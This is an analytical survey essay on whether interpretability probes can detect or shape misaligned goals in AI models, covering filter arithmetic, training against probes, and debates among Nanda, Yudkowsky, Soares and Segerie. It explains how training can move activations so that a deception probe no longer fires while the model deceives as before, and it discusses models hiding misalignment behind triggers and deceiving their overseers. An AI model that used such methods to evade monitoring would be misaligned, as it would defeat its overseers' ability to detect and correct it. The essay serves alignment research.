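With these error rates, the last factor is 9.5, so odds of 4 to 1 that the goal is good become 38 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 2. If training never produces a good goal, the odds are zero both before and after the test, so detection helps only if training sometimes succeeds.

This dependence disappears in Colognese's idealisation, where the detector never misses a bad model (m = 0). Every accepted model is then good as long as some runs succeed, and a poor training process only increases the number of runs needed. At a 95% failure rate, it would take about 21 runs to get each accepted model. If the detector can miss bad models, a poor training process also makes it more likely that an accepted model has bad goals.

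Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), had made a similar calculation. He imagined that 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If developers try training ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% without the test. He used this to show that developers who detect misalignment can discard the model, in answer to the view that they can only halt AI development or train against the detector. He accepted that discarding models may not be enough. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the test raises the chance of alignment to about 2%.

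To use this arithmetic, developers would need to know m, which they can't learn from how many models pass. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the test catches 99% of misalignment or 60%. In the example where a fifth of runs go wrong, 0.3% of accepted models would be bad with the first test and 9.5% with the second. The post proposes planting known faults of varying strength in models and counting how many the test finds, as researchers do when they audit model organisms. This measures how well the test finds planted faults, but a goal that arose by itself could be harder to find.

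Developers who respond to an alarm by retraining the same model, instead of discarding it, may remove the bad goal or only the signs that the detector responds to. The last row of the table shows the second case. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, the share of bad models among those accepted rises from 2.6% to 11.6%. The number of runs per accepted model falls slightly, so the process would appear to the developers to have improved.

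Something like this can happen with tests of behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide such misalignment behind contextual triggers. The interventions tested include further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The researchers scored the models' answers, so their results don't give a miss rate for a detector that reads internals. But activations also depend on the input, so a probe could miss the problem too if nobody runs it on the triggering context. For similar reasons, Amodei wants developers to treat the scan as a held-out test and consult it sparingly.

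### When one failure predicts the next

The weakest assumption in the filter arithmetic is that training runs are independent of each other. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls this assumption "very unrealistic". Successive runs may differ only in a few settings. Even developers who try quite different ideas take them from the same research community, whose members may share a mistake about how hard alignment is.

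Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 20% failure rate applies to the training recipe rather than to each run, so there is a 20% chance that every model made with the recipe has a bad goal and otherwise every model has a good one. The detector still misses 10% of bad models, at random. Developers who keep retraining until a model passes will now end up with a bad one 20% of the time, the same as with no detector. If the recipe is bad, it will take about ten runs on average to produce a model that the detector misses.

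They would do better to abandon the recipe at the first alarm. Then 2.6% of accepted models are bad, as in the original calculation, compared with 6.3% if they allow themselves three runs. The first alarm raises the probability that the recipe is bad from 20% to 82%. Trying again would be reasonable if runs were independent, because the next run would still have a 20% chance of producing a bad model.

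The cost of training gives developers a reason to make their attempts less independent. The reply to MacDermott supposes that a company might throw away several training runs at $10 billion each before losing patience. At that price, seven runs for one accepted model would cost $70 billion. The obvious way to save money is to go back to a partly trained model and repeat only the last stage, but then all the attempts share whatever the model learned earlier, and their failures are more likely to coincide.

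The same reply suggests that developers would do better to run a good detector on models they don't intend to release, learn which training ideas tend to produce bad goals, and drop those ideas. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly lists studying ways to prevent misalignment among the benefits of detection. Dropping bad training ideas improves b itself, which repeated sampling leaves unchanged. The danger is that developers will also keep ideas that produce bad goals the detector misses, so the miss rate may rise as the apparent failure rate falls.

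MacDermott's post notes that several decent detectors could together be as good as one excellent detector, provided they are independent, but detectors can also share errors. In the example where a fifth of runs fail, a model might have to pass two detectors that each miss 10% of bad models and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If the detectors' errors are independent, only 0.3% of accepted models would be bad. If both make the same errors, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 2.6%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about safety measures in general and compares how much the failure modes of seven alignment techniques overlap. Two probes trained on the same examples of deception would be unlikely to make independent errors, however accurate each was alone.

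Suppose developers have a detector they trust, and it finds bad goals in every model they train, whichever known method they use. They have learned that they shouldn't release any of these models, which is very valuable if they act on it. But they still need a better training method to produce a model they can release.

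## The case for using internals to shape goals during training

Developers might train better models by letting the readings of a bad-goal detector influence what a model learns, so that the right goal develops under supervision. They would not have to write a goal into the network, as Wentworth proposed, or keep discarding models until one passed.

Using internals in training is appealing because some things are easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the examples of whether a model did something for the right reasons and whether it behaved well only because it knew it was in training. With a suitable reading of the CoinRun agents' internals, for example, training could have favoured agents whose choices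 depended on the coin.

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has made this its research programme. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, 2026) compares ordinary training to selective breeding and the company's own approach to genetic engineering. The comparison is a little misleading, because Goodfire rejects the idea of writing networks by hand. It wants developers to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and choose which of those lessons the model absorbs.

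### Ways to let a reading influence training

Nanda separates several techniques that the debate often lumps together. One adds a probe's score to the loss:

L_total = L_task + λ·s(h)

Here s(h) is the score and λ sets how much it counts. The training algorithm backpropagates through the probe to compute how each activation should change to lower the score. For a linear probe with weights w, that change is always in the direction −w.

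In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract the score from the reward:

R = R_task − λ·s(h)

Training uses only one number for each answer. No gradient passes through the probe, so training doesn't directly optimize the model to fool it, although the model may still learn to do so by trial and error. One commenter on Nanda's post expected this to be worse than passing gradients through the probe, because a trick aimed at one probe's weights might fool only that probe, whereas a trick found by trial and error might fool others too. Nanda replied that nobody knew and that somebody should run the experiment.

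Developers can also change the activations during training without using a score, by steering them or ablating an unwanted direction. With any of these methods, they can keep the original probe or direction throughout or refit it periodically as the model's activations change.

### The most forbidden technique

The main objection to using internals in training is that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, made this objection in 2022, writing that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*).

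A small example shows why the loss doesn't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose the probe in the earlier worked example, with w = (1, 0) and b = −2, detects deception. A deceptive answer produces the activations (3, 4), which score 0.73, and an honest one produces (0, 4), which score 0.12. Training could lower the first score by making the model honest, or by subtracting 3 from the first number in every activation vector and adjusting later layers to compensate. In the second case, the deceptive answer would score 0.12 and the honest one less than 0.01, so the probe wouldn't flag either answer, even though the model would deceive exactly as before.

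Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gave the practice its usual name, "the most forbidden technique", in 2025. His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique developers use to examine that method. Developers need that technique to detect misbehavior, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. This is the argument for a held-out test, because training on the detector could raise the miss rate in the filter arithmetic without anyone noticing.

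A commenter on Nanda's post added that internals are the last line of defence. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. If they train on that too, they can still check the activations. But if they also train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they have nothing left to check. The commenter also expected AI companies to adopt any useful technique of this kind unless somebody had already proved that it hid misbehaviour, when the companies should have to show that it doesn't.

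The danger isn't hypothetical, since researchers have shown that they can train models to escape probes.

### An isolated demand for rigour?

Nanda thinks critics hold training on internals to a higher standard than any other technique. All training optimises a proxy for good behaviour, and models can learn to satisfy a proxy based on their outputs without behaving well. He sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Whether training on internals is acceptable depends on how models respond to it, which researchers can measure.

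He also objects to treating interpretability as a single test that training either breaks or leaves intact. If training makes a linear probe unreliable, a nonlinear probe might still work, and so might an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). He adds that interpretability may not be a useful test to begin with, writing, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust."

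If a lie detector is too unreliable to audit a model, developers lose little by giving it up as a test, but it is also a doubtful training signal. Nanda's argument is a better case for researching this kind of training than for using it, and he presents it that way. He doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm. He thought companies were unlikely to do so soon, because changing their training systems would be too much trouble. One commenter disagreed and estimated that the changes would take a few days.

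### Giving gradient descent an easier option

Nanda expects these techniques to work best when they influence how a model generalises. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that training uses to lower the loss, tends towards whichever solution is easiest to reach. When the model can do well on the task in a way the developers want, their intervention only has to make the unwanted solution harder to reach than the wanted one. The intervention has to be very robust if getting around it is the only way to do well.

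Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, is the standard example. Training data full of insecure code fits both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be malicious", and the model partly learns the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the result as broad but uneven, because the model's answers get much worse on some test questions than on others. They tried different learning schedules to see whether training would settle on another solution, but found no strong run that fit the training data equally well and was better aligned in general.

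As a rough picture, suppose each solution has a cost that reflects how hard it is for training to reach. Let c_n be the cost of the narrow lesson, c_b the cost of the broad one, and e the extra cost of learning the broad one in spite of the intervention. Training will favour the narrow lesson if

e > c_n − c_b

A weak intervention is enough if the narrow lesson is only slightly harder to learn, but no intervention will have a lasting effect if no narrow lesson fits the data, because c_n is then effectively infinite.

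Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), which Nanda helped to develop, applies this idea. The researchers look for directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and ablate them throughout fine-tuning. Later layers then receive no signal along an ablated direction, so training doesn't strengthen a weight for writing to that direction. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some reason to think that such directions exist. In their experiments, narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap. Nanda says only that the method "seems to somewhat work".

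A similar approach fails in an example from Goodfire, which trained a model on basic maths written in the style of a pirate and used a sparse autoencoder to break the resulting weight update into recognisable features. Goodfire reports that if developers try to keep only the maths by simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient, the model still learns the pirate talk another way. The rough picture above explains why. Every example is in pirate talk, so a model can't predict the text well without it, whereas a model can write insecure code without being malicious in general. Goodfire says that other algorithms can keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a sceptical response, grants that choosing among the parts of a gradient is structurally different from punishing bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference would matter.

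### Keeping beliefs out of reach

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models, and calls straightforward training on the models' internals "almost definitely a very bad idea". But he thinks the brain-like systems he studies could avoid the most obvious way for such training to fail.

Byrnes takes human compassion as his model. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. Something in the brain must therefore turn a belief into a reward signal, which is a form of training on internals. In Byrnes's account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. Prediction errors train the beliefs, and rewards train the desires. In the value function described earlier, the concepts belong to the system's beliefs and the values attached to them belong to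 its desires. A deception probe that reads the beliefs can change the reward, making deceptive plans less attractive, without putting direct pressure on the beliefs it reads. As Byrnes puts it, "The loop doesn't close." A language model has no such division, so a penalty on its activations can alter the representation that the probe depends on.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Suppose also, for illustration, that each would earn a reward of 10 if nobody noticed, the penalty for an alarm is 8, and an honest plan earns 6. The detectable plan earns 2, less than the honest plan, and dies out. But if the system happens to try the undetectable one, it earns 10, and learning makes that plan more common. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also earn a little more than its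 rivals and lead the system towards one that avoids detection entirely.

Byrnes still considers this much less hopeless than trying the same with language models, because the reward can't directly create an undetectable plan that isn't already there. This is less reassuring the more such plans a capable system would think of for itself, and it may think of many. He doesn't present the design as a complete solution, and he notes that human compassion isn't reliable either. One commenter suggested updating only the weights responsible for a language model's desires, but admitted that such weights might not exist.

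### Training a small model against toxicity probes

The experiments so far use small models and fairly simple behaviours. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried to make Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters and no alignment training, give fewer toxic replies to toxic comments. They fitted each linear probe on 500 of the model's replies, which an ordinary text classifier had labelled.

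In one experiment, a language model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. A probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the less toxic one. No gradient passed through the probe. The share of toxic replies on 100 test prompts fell from 23% to 14%. When a text classifier picked the replies instead, the share fell to 11%.

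The effect on detection was the opposite of what Mowshowitz's rule predicts. Wehner and Fritz kept two probes out of training and fitted new ones afterwards. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| What chose the preferred replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.994 | 0.992 |

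Training on outputs alone damaged the internal test more than training on the probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to satisfy a probe favors preserving the features that the probe reads. This is a guess, and they ran each experiment only once.

In their other experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model on toxic comments and added a penalty from the probe to the loss, with gradients passing through the probe. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the penalty may have had no effect. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, and new probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together, which would leave their order almost unchanged. The same thing happens in the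 two-number example above, where changing b from −2 to 1 would repair the probe.

Toxicity is an easy case because it is visible in the text. Wehner and Fritz also couldn't tell whether the DPO model had stopped producing toxic thoughts or had only stopped expressing them.

### Does refitting the probe help or hurt?

Nanda worried most that refitting the probe during training, every hundred steps or so, would put pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. If developers train against a frozen probe instead, he reasoned, they can probably fit another one afterwards. He conceded that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

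*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), published in September, tested this directly. To study harmful answers, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which had no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had removed. At each step the model answered 16 prompts, the probe scored the activations, and the researchers adjusted the model to reduce

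L = L_probe + β·L_KL

L_probe falls to zero once every token scores safely on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. L_KL penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary requests, and β sets the relative weight of the two terms. The researchers tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear ones. They either froze the probes, updated them after every step, or replaced them with new ones after every step. Training lasted up to 50 steps. The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 new requests were, from 0 (harmless) to 1.

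| Treatment of the probes | Mistral, linear | Mistral, nonlinear | Llama, linear | Llama, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Replaced | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With a frozen probe, L_probe fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved across the boundary together, much as in the two-number example. With updated or replaced probes, this way of lowering the loss stopped working and the behaviour changed. Refitting was more effective, as Nanda had expected.

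The training did not make the models hard to probe, a result he had not expected. New linear probes fitted after training with updated probes reached an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. Results were similar after training with frozen or replaced probes, although replacement made some of the later layers harder to read. The linear probe's direction rotated by up to 90 degrees during training, which is less significant than it sounds because activation vectors have so many dimensions that quite different directions can work equally well. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes, all fitted to the same untrained model, differed from each other by about 75 degrees on average.

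This result counts against Nanda's prediction but doesn't refute it. He expected refitting to break probes eventually, and 50 steps of 16 prompts is very little training. The test of the new probes was also fairly easy, since they only had to tell harmful texts from harmless ones in a public dataset, which remains possible as long as the model understands what it reads. A developer worried about deception instead needs to know whether a probe can still detect the model's own intention to deceive.

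The researchers did train a third model, Qwen3-14B, against dishonesty. Its score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise claims to believe, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probes. They chose the best stage of training using the same 100 MASK prompts, so the higher scores are probably slightly inflated. New probes still separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the kind of data used in training, with an AUC of 0.98 or more. On MASK itself, their AUC was only 0.69 to 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 of the original model's probe.

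### What the models learned instead

A probe can penalise a bad answer without specifying what the model should say instead. When someone asked the retrained Llama model for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models with updated probes, and a large share were broken text, especially from Mistral. The honesty training went better, and Qwen3-14B's answers remained coherent and relevant.

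The harmless behaviour was also much less durable than setting a goal requires. It withstood an attempt to remove refusals, which raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. However, when the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 benign conversations, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained with updated nonlinear probes, and only from 0.11 to 0.12 in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

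### Rewards from a frozen copy

In its main result, Goodfire avoided the problem of activations changing during training by reading them from a frozen copy of the original model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Probes flagged doubtful claims in its answers, and the model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections, and their scores became part of the reward. These grading probes ran on the frozen copy as it read the new text. Changes to the trained model's activations could therefore affect these scores only by changing what it wrote.

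Hallucinations, meaning false claims, fell by 58%, but most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, after training was finished. These corrections made the model more careful in what followed, which accounted for about 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, which is the part relevant to shaping a model's goals. The model made about as many claims as before, 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6, so it hadn't simply learned to say less.

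The grading probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, calls this an encouraging first data point for using interpretability in training without ruining it as a test. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result. Hallucination is also a favorable case, because a model has no evident reason to hide it.

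Using a frozen copy loses part of the appeal of internals, because the copy can be used to judge whether the text looks like a good correction but can't be used to tell why the trained model wrote it. If two models write the same words, one honestly and one to win the developers' trust, they get the same reward. This makes the method similar to an ordinary reward model, a separate network that scores outputs. The method's advantage is its low price. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimated that a large language model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

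A detector can also fail as a training signal even when the network hasn't learned to evade it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes features in a robot's control network that seemed to be associated with success. Choosing actions that scored much higher on those features did not make the robot succeed more often. The researchers had not trained the network, so it could not have learned to evade the detector.

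Goodfire's founders acknowledge that their techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models today, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with two of them.

### What has to stay out of training

Goodfire also admits a tension between training on interpretability and testing with it. It proposes that developers train with one set of techniques and test with another. This helps only if the two sets fail in different ways. An activation oracle may differ enough from a linear probe, but Nanda says nobody knows whether training against a probe would damage such oracles.

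Keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which four models went through reinforcement learning that never used the probe. Afterwards, the probe's average AUC on unfamiliar kinds of data was 0.376, which is worse than guessing. In the paper's own experiments, truth probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer, meaning they ranked true and false almost backwards. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.000, even on a model that reinforcement learning had taught to lie. A likely reason is that when a model is being truthful, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give. A probe fitted only on such cases can learn to detect the answer the model is about to give, and it will then fail when that answer isn't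 the true one.

Developers who want a held-out test therefore need to hold back labelled examples, not just a finished probe, so they can build a new probe after training. These must include examples of the model deceiving someone, which are easy to collect if the developers instructed the model to lie or rewarded it for lying. If the model learned to deceive without anyone intending it, they would first have to detect the deception.

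## The case that neither role can be relied on

Some researchers doubt that interpretability will ever be dependable enough to detect or set a model's goals. A deception detector is hard to build if developers first need examples of the model's deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even with a working detector, developers would have no way to fix what it found. They conclude that developers should stop building more powerful AI. Neel Nanda thinks that no current method can reliably show that a superintelligent system is safe, and concludes that interpretability should be one safeguard among several.

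### An alarm without a remedy

In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer an argument they have heard from several people in the AI industry. The argument is that an AI that plans to deceive its operators must at some point think that deceiving them would be useful, and that developers could catch this thought because they can inspect everything inside the AI. If there were too many thoughts to read, other AIs could help.

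Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers are bad at reading an AI's thoughts and that the task will get harder as AIs get smarter. A weak AI monitor would probably struggle too, and one clever enough to succeed might itself be dangerous. Even if an alarm did detect a worrying thought, developers could train the model until the alarm stopped, which might only teach the model to hide the thought, as Yudkowsky warned in 2022. When researchers briefly trained models against refitted probes, the models remained fairly easy to probe, but they had no evident reason to hide anything.

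Yudkowsky and Soares think the deeper problem is why an AI would consider subverting its operators at all. If its preferences differ from theirs, it really would get more of what it wants by doing so, and an AI that is good at noticing useful opportunities elsewhere is likely to notice this one too. Developers therefore can't count on finding a separate "deceptive part" to remove. They need a model that actually prefers good outcomes, and an alarm for deceptive thoughts gives them no method of making one. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that reading an AI's thoughts would be helpful, but call it "a far cry from understanding a mind in detail" or knowing how to change it.

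In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the submersible Titan as their main illustration. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors and cited them when people said the hull would fail. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in hull strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After several more deep dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that OceanGate had measurements but no theory of which ones indicated danger, and that AI developers are in the same position. The example also supports a more hopeful conclusion, because a cautious company could have stopped diving after the bang without any theory of carbon fibre.

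*Will there be warning shots?*, another of the supplements, compares this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

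### What the case for stopping needs

The argument depends heavily on how often training produces good goals. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares believe developers will almost certainly fail to give AIs drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training. The filter arithmetic implies that discarding the models an imperfect detector flags helps much less if training almost always fails, so their argument requires failure to be that common. Lawfare's review of the book counts the difficulty of alignment among three open questions that they don't conclusively settle.

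They also require that no way of repairing goals will arrive in time and that developers won't get a second chance after a failure. A working version of Wentworth's retargeting proposal would make the first premise false. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such a method is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that none of the difficulties he discusses would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that researchers aren't on course to overcome them in practice before the first critical attempt.

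Even without a remedy, an imperfect alarm is useful to developers who are willing to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that catches only a fraction of deceptive thoughts. Suppose it catches 20% of them, independently of one another, and that a model has 20 such thoughts during testing. The chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^20 ≈ 0.99

so the developers would almost certainly get a warning. They would still have to investigate it. An alarm that misfired on only one harmless thought in a thousand would have a 63% chance of going off at least once in a thousand harmless thoughts.

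Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect developers to stop. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes other parts of Yudkowsky's case, shares some of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he grants that there may be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI, and that the world could well respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk. This weakens the case for relying on detection because, even if detection worked, the people who had to act on a warning might respond badly.

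### Why a clean scan proves little

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route, and even the only one, to highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The reasoning was that a sophisticated deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he still accepts that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but argues that interpretability's flaws are equally serious.

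Some of the flaws would remain even if no model ever tried to hide anything. Networks can spread a feature across many neurons, and tools such as sparse autoencoders miss part of what a network computes. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is thinking, so they must judge their tools by indirect measures of varying quality. Models have some clean, understandable mechanisms, but they also seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be among the clean mechanisms, but he isn't sure.

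These problems make it very hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception have learned something important, while those who find nothing may simply have missed it. Suppose a detector is the only safeguard, and its developers want 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one deceptive model in a thousand. Even if it never made a mistake, they would have to test it on about 3,000 independent examples, because

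0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

Those examples would have to resemble the superintelligent deceivers that the developers were worried about. Nobody could safely assemble such a collection.

One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another agreed in principle, but said existing explanations accounted for more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda worried that many pieces which each made sense might combine into something nobody had foreseen. He also thought a superintelligence might smuggle something harmful into a system researchers believed they understood.

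He is not very confident in this forecast, which covers research by humans without a major change of approach. He doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover, and he thinks they could plausibly exist before superintelligence.

Nanda's argument assumes much less than Yudkowsky and Soares's. He could be right that developers would never reach 99.9% even if training usually produced good goals and developers responded sensibly to every alarm. His argument is about evaluating and monitoring models, but it also applies to setting their goals. Developers who wrote a new goal into a superintelligent model would need to verify that it governed the model's behaviour in situations they had never tested, and it would be just as hard to prove that nothing was wrong.

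### When a second unreliable check helps

Nanda would still use interpretability, because a flawed check is valuable if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive models. The share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4% if their errors are independent

20% if their errors coincide completely

Real checks would probably fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of deceptive models that both miss is 4% + 16%·ρ, or 12% when ρ is 0.5.

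There is some reason to expect a low correlation between the errors of behavioural tests and those of probes. A model that recognises a behavioural test can act well until it ends, but that needn't change what a probe reads. Another commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that companies work hard to make their models sound like friendly chatbots. Researchers who deliberately train a model to have a flaw don't usually put that effort into theirs, so their experiments may make behavioural tests look more trustworthy than they would be on a commercial model. Both checks could still miss a form of deception that researchers had never imagined.

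Five independent checks that each missed 20% of deceptive models would together miss only 0.03%, which seems to meet Nanda's standard easily. But if 1% of deceptive models could fool every check, adding more checks would never bring the share missed below 1%. A superintelligent model with information about the checks might search for a plan that passed them all. Nanda therefore sees most of the value in checking systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent. He suggests that a probe that uses little compute could run on these systems all the time and, when it flagged something suspicious, trigger a test that uses more, such as having another model read the chain of thought.

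### Is interpretability worth including at all?

A portfolio of safeguards needs interpretability only if interpretability adds something that easier methods don't. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) doubted that it did, writing that whatever anyone wanted to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it."

Segerie noted that interpretability usually explained discoveries researchers had already made by other means. For example, language models suddenly get better at copying earlier text at a certain point in training. Researchers could see this by measuring performance, and interpretability showed only that the improvement coincided with the appearance of components called induction heads. He also thought it was a mistake to search a model for dangerous features, because a feature that responds to guns might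 just help the model recognise them. A deceptive model might also contain no plan to find. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power might have no plan for doing so, but still take the chance if one came.

Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a GPT-style model, it would probably have found it through ordinary prompting. He was more hopeful about setting goals. He called retargeting the search "a promising quest" because developers wouldn't have to understand the whole model. But he didn't see how to use steering reliably against deception.

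Segerie's preference for simple methods has held up better than his dismissal of interpretability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, a simple and "boring" technique that works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda points to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Simple steering worked better on Claude Sonnet than complex methods did. If steering can make a model less aware of a test, it can make the behavioural test more informative, so studying internals and studying behaviour are partly complementary. Segerie was right to doubt that researchers would soon reverse-engineer a whole model, and Nanda's team has moved away from that ambition.

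The stronger evidence for Segerie comes from Christopher Potts, who defends the field but admits in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he has no success story in which interpretability made AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody examined the model's internals to find or fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing in the same month, said that sycophancy was still a problem and that nobody could explain in detail what caused it. If they are right, the case shows that behavioural methods can catch a fault without interpretability, and that developers may not understand what they have fixed.

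Potts, who works at Stanford, also answers the claim that neural networks are impossible to understand. He thinks they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that researchers will succeed in time. He also lists useful results, such as image classifiers that interpretability helped improve, but these would worry Segerie, who warned that successful interpretability could also make AI more capable.

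Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. This is close to Nanda's portfolio, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because Potts offers no remedy for the problems a better test might reveal.

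### Where the sceptics disagree

Nanda agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody has a reliable way to make superintelligence safe, but they disagree about what to do with safeguards that are merely better than nothing. Nanda lists three options: not building superintelligence, relying on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or going ahead without fully reliable safeguards and trying to improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares accept only the first. They regard the hope that AIs will do the alignment work as a sign of an immature field, and they doubt that developers can learn enough from weaker systems to handle one that could kill everyone the first time it fails.

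They would probably also disagree about how safeguards affect the people who use them. The overall risk from a dangerous model is

P(catastrophe) = P(release) × P(catastrophe if released)

Suppose developers have a 40% chance of releasing a model that would then have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 20%. If extra safeguards halve the danger after release but reassure the developers enough to make them twice as likely to release the model, the total risk is still 20%. OceanGate similarly used its sensors as a reason to keep diving. Nanda's case for adding layers is therefore strongest when developers would release the model anyway, and weakest when they would release it because of the new layer.

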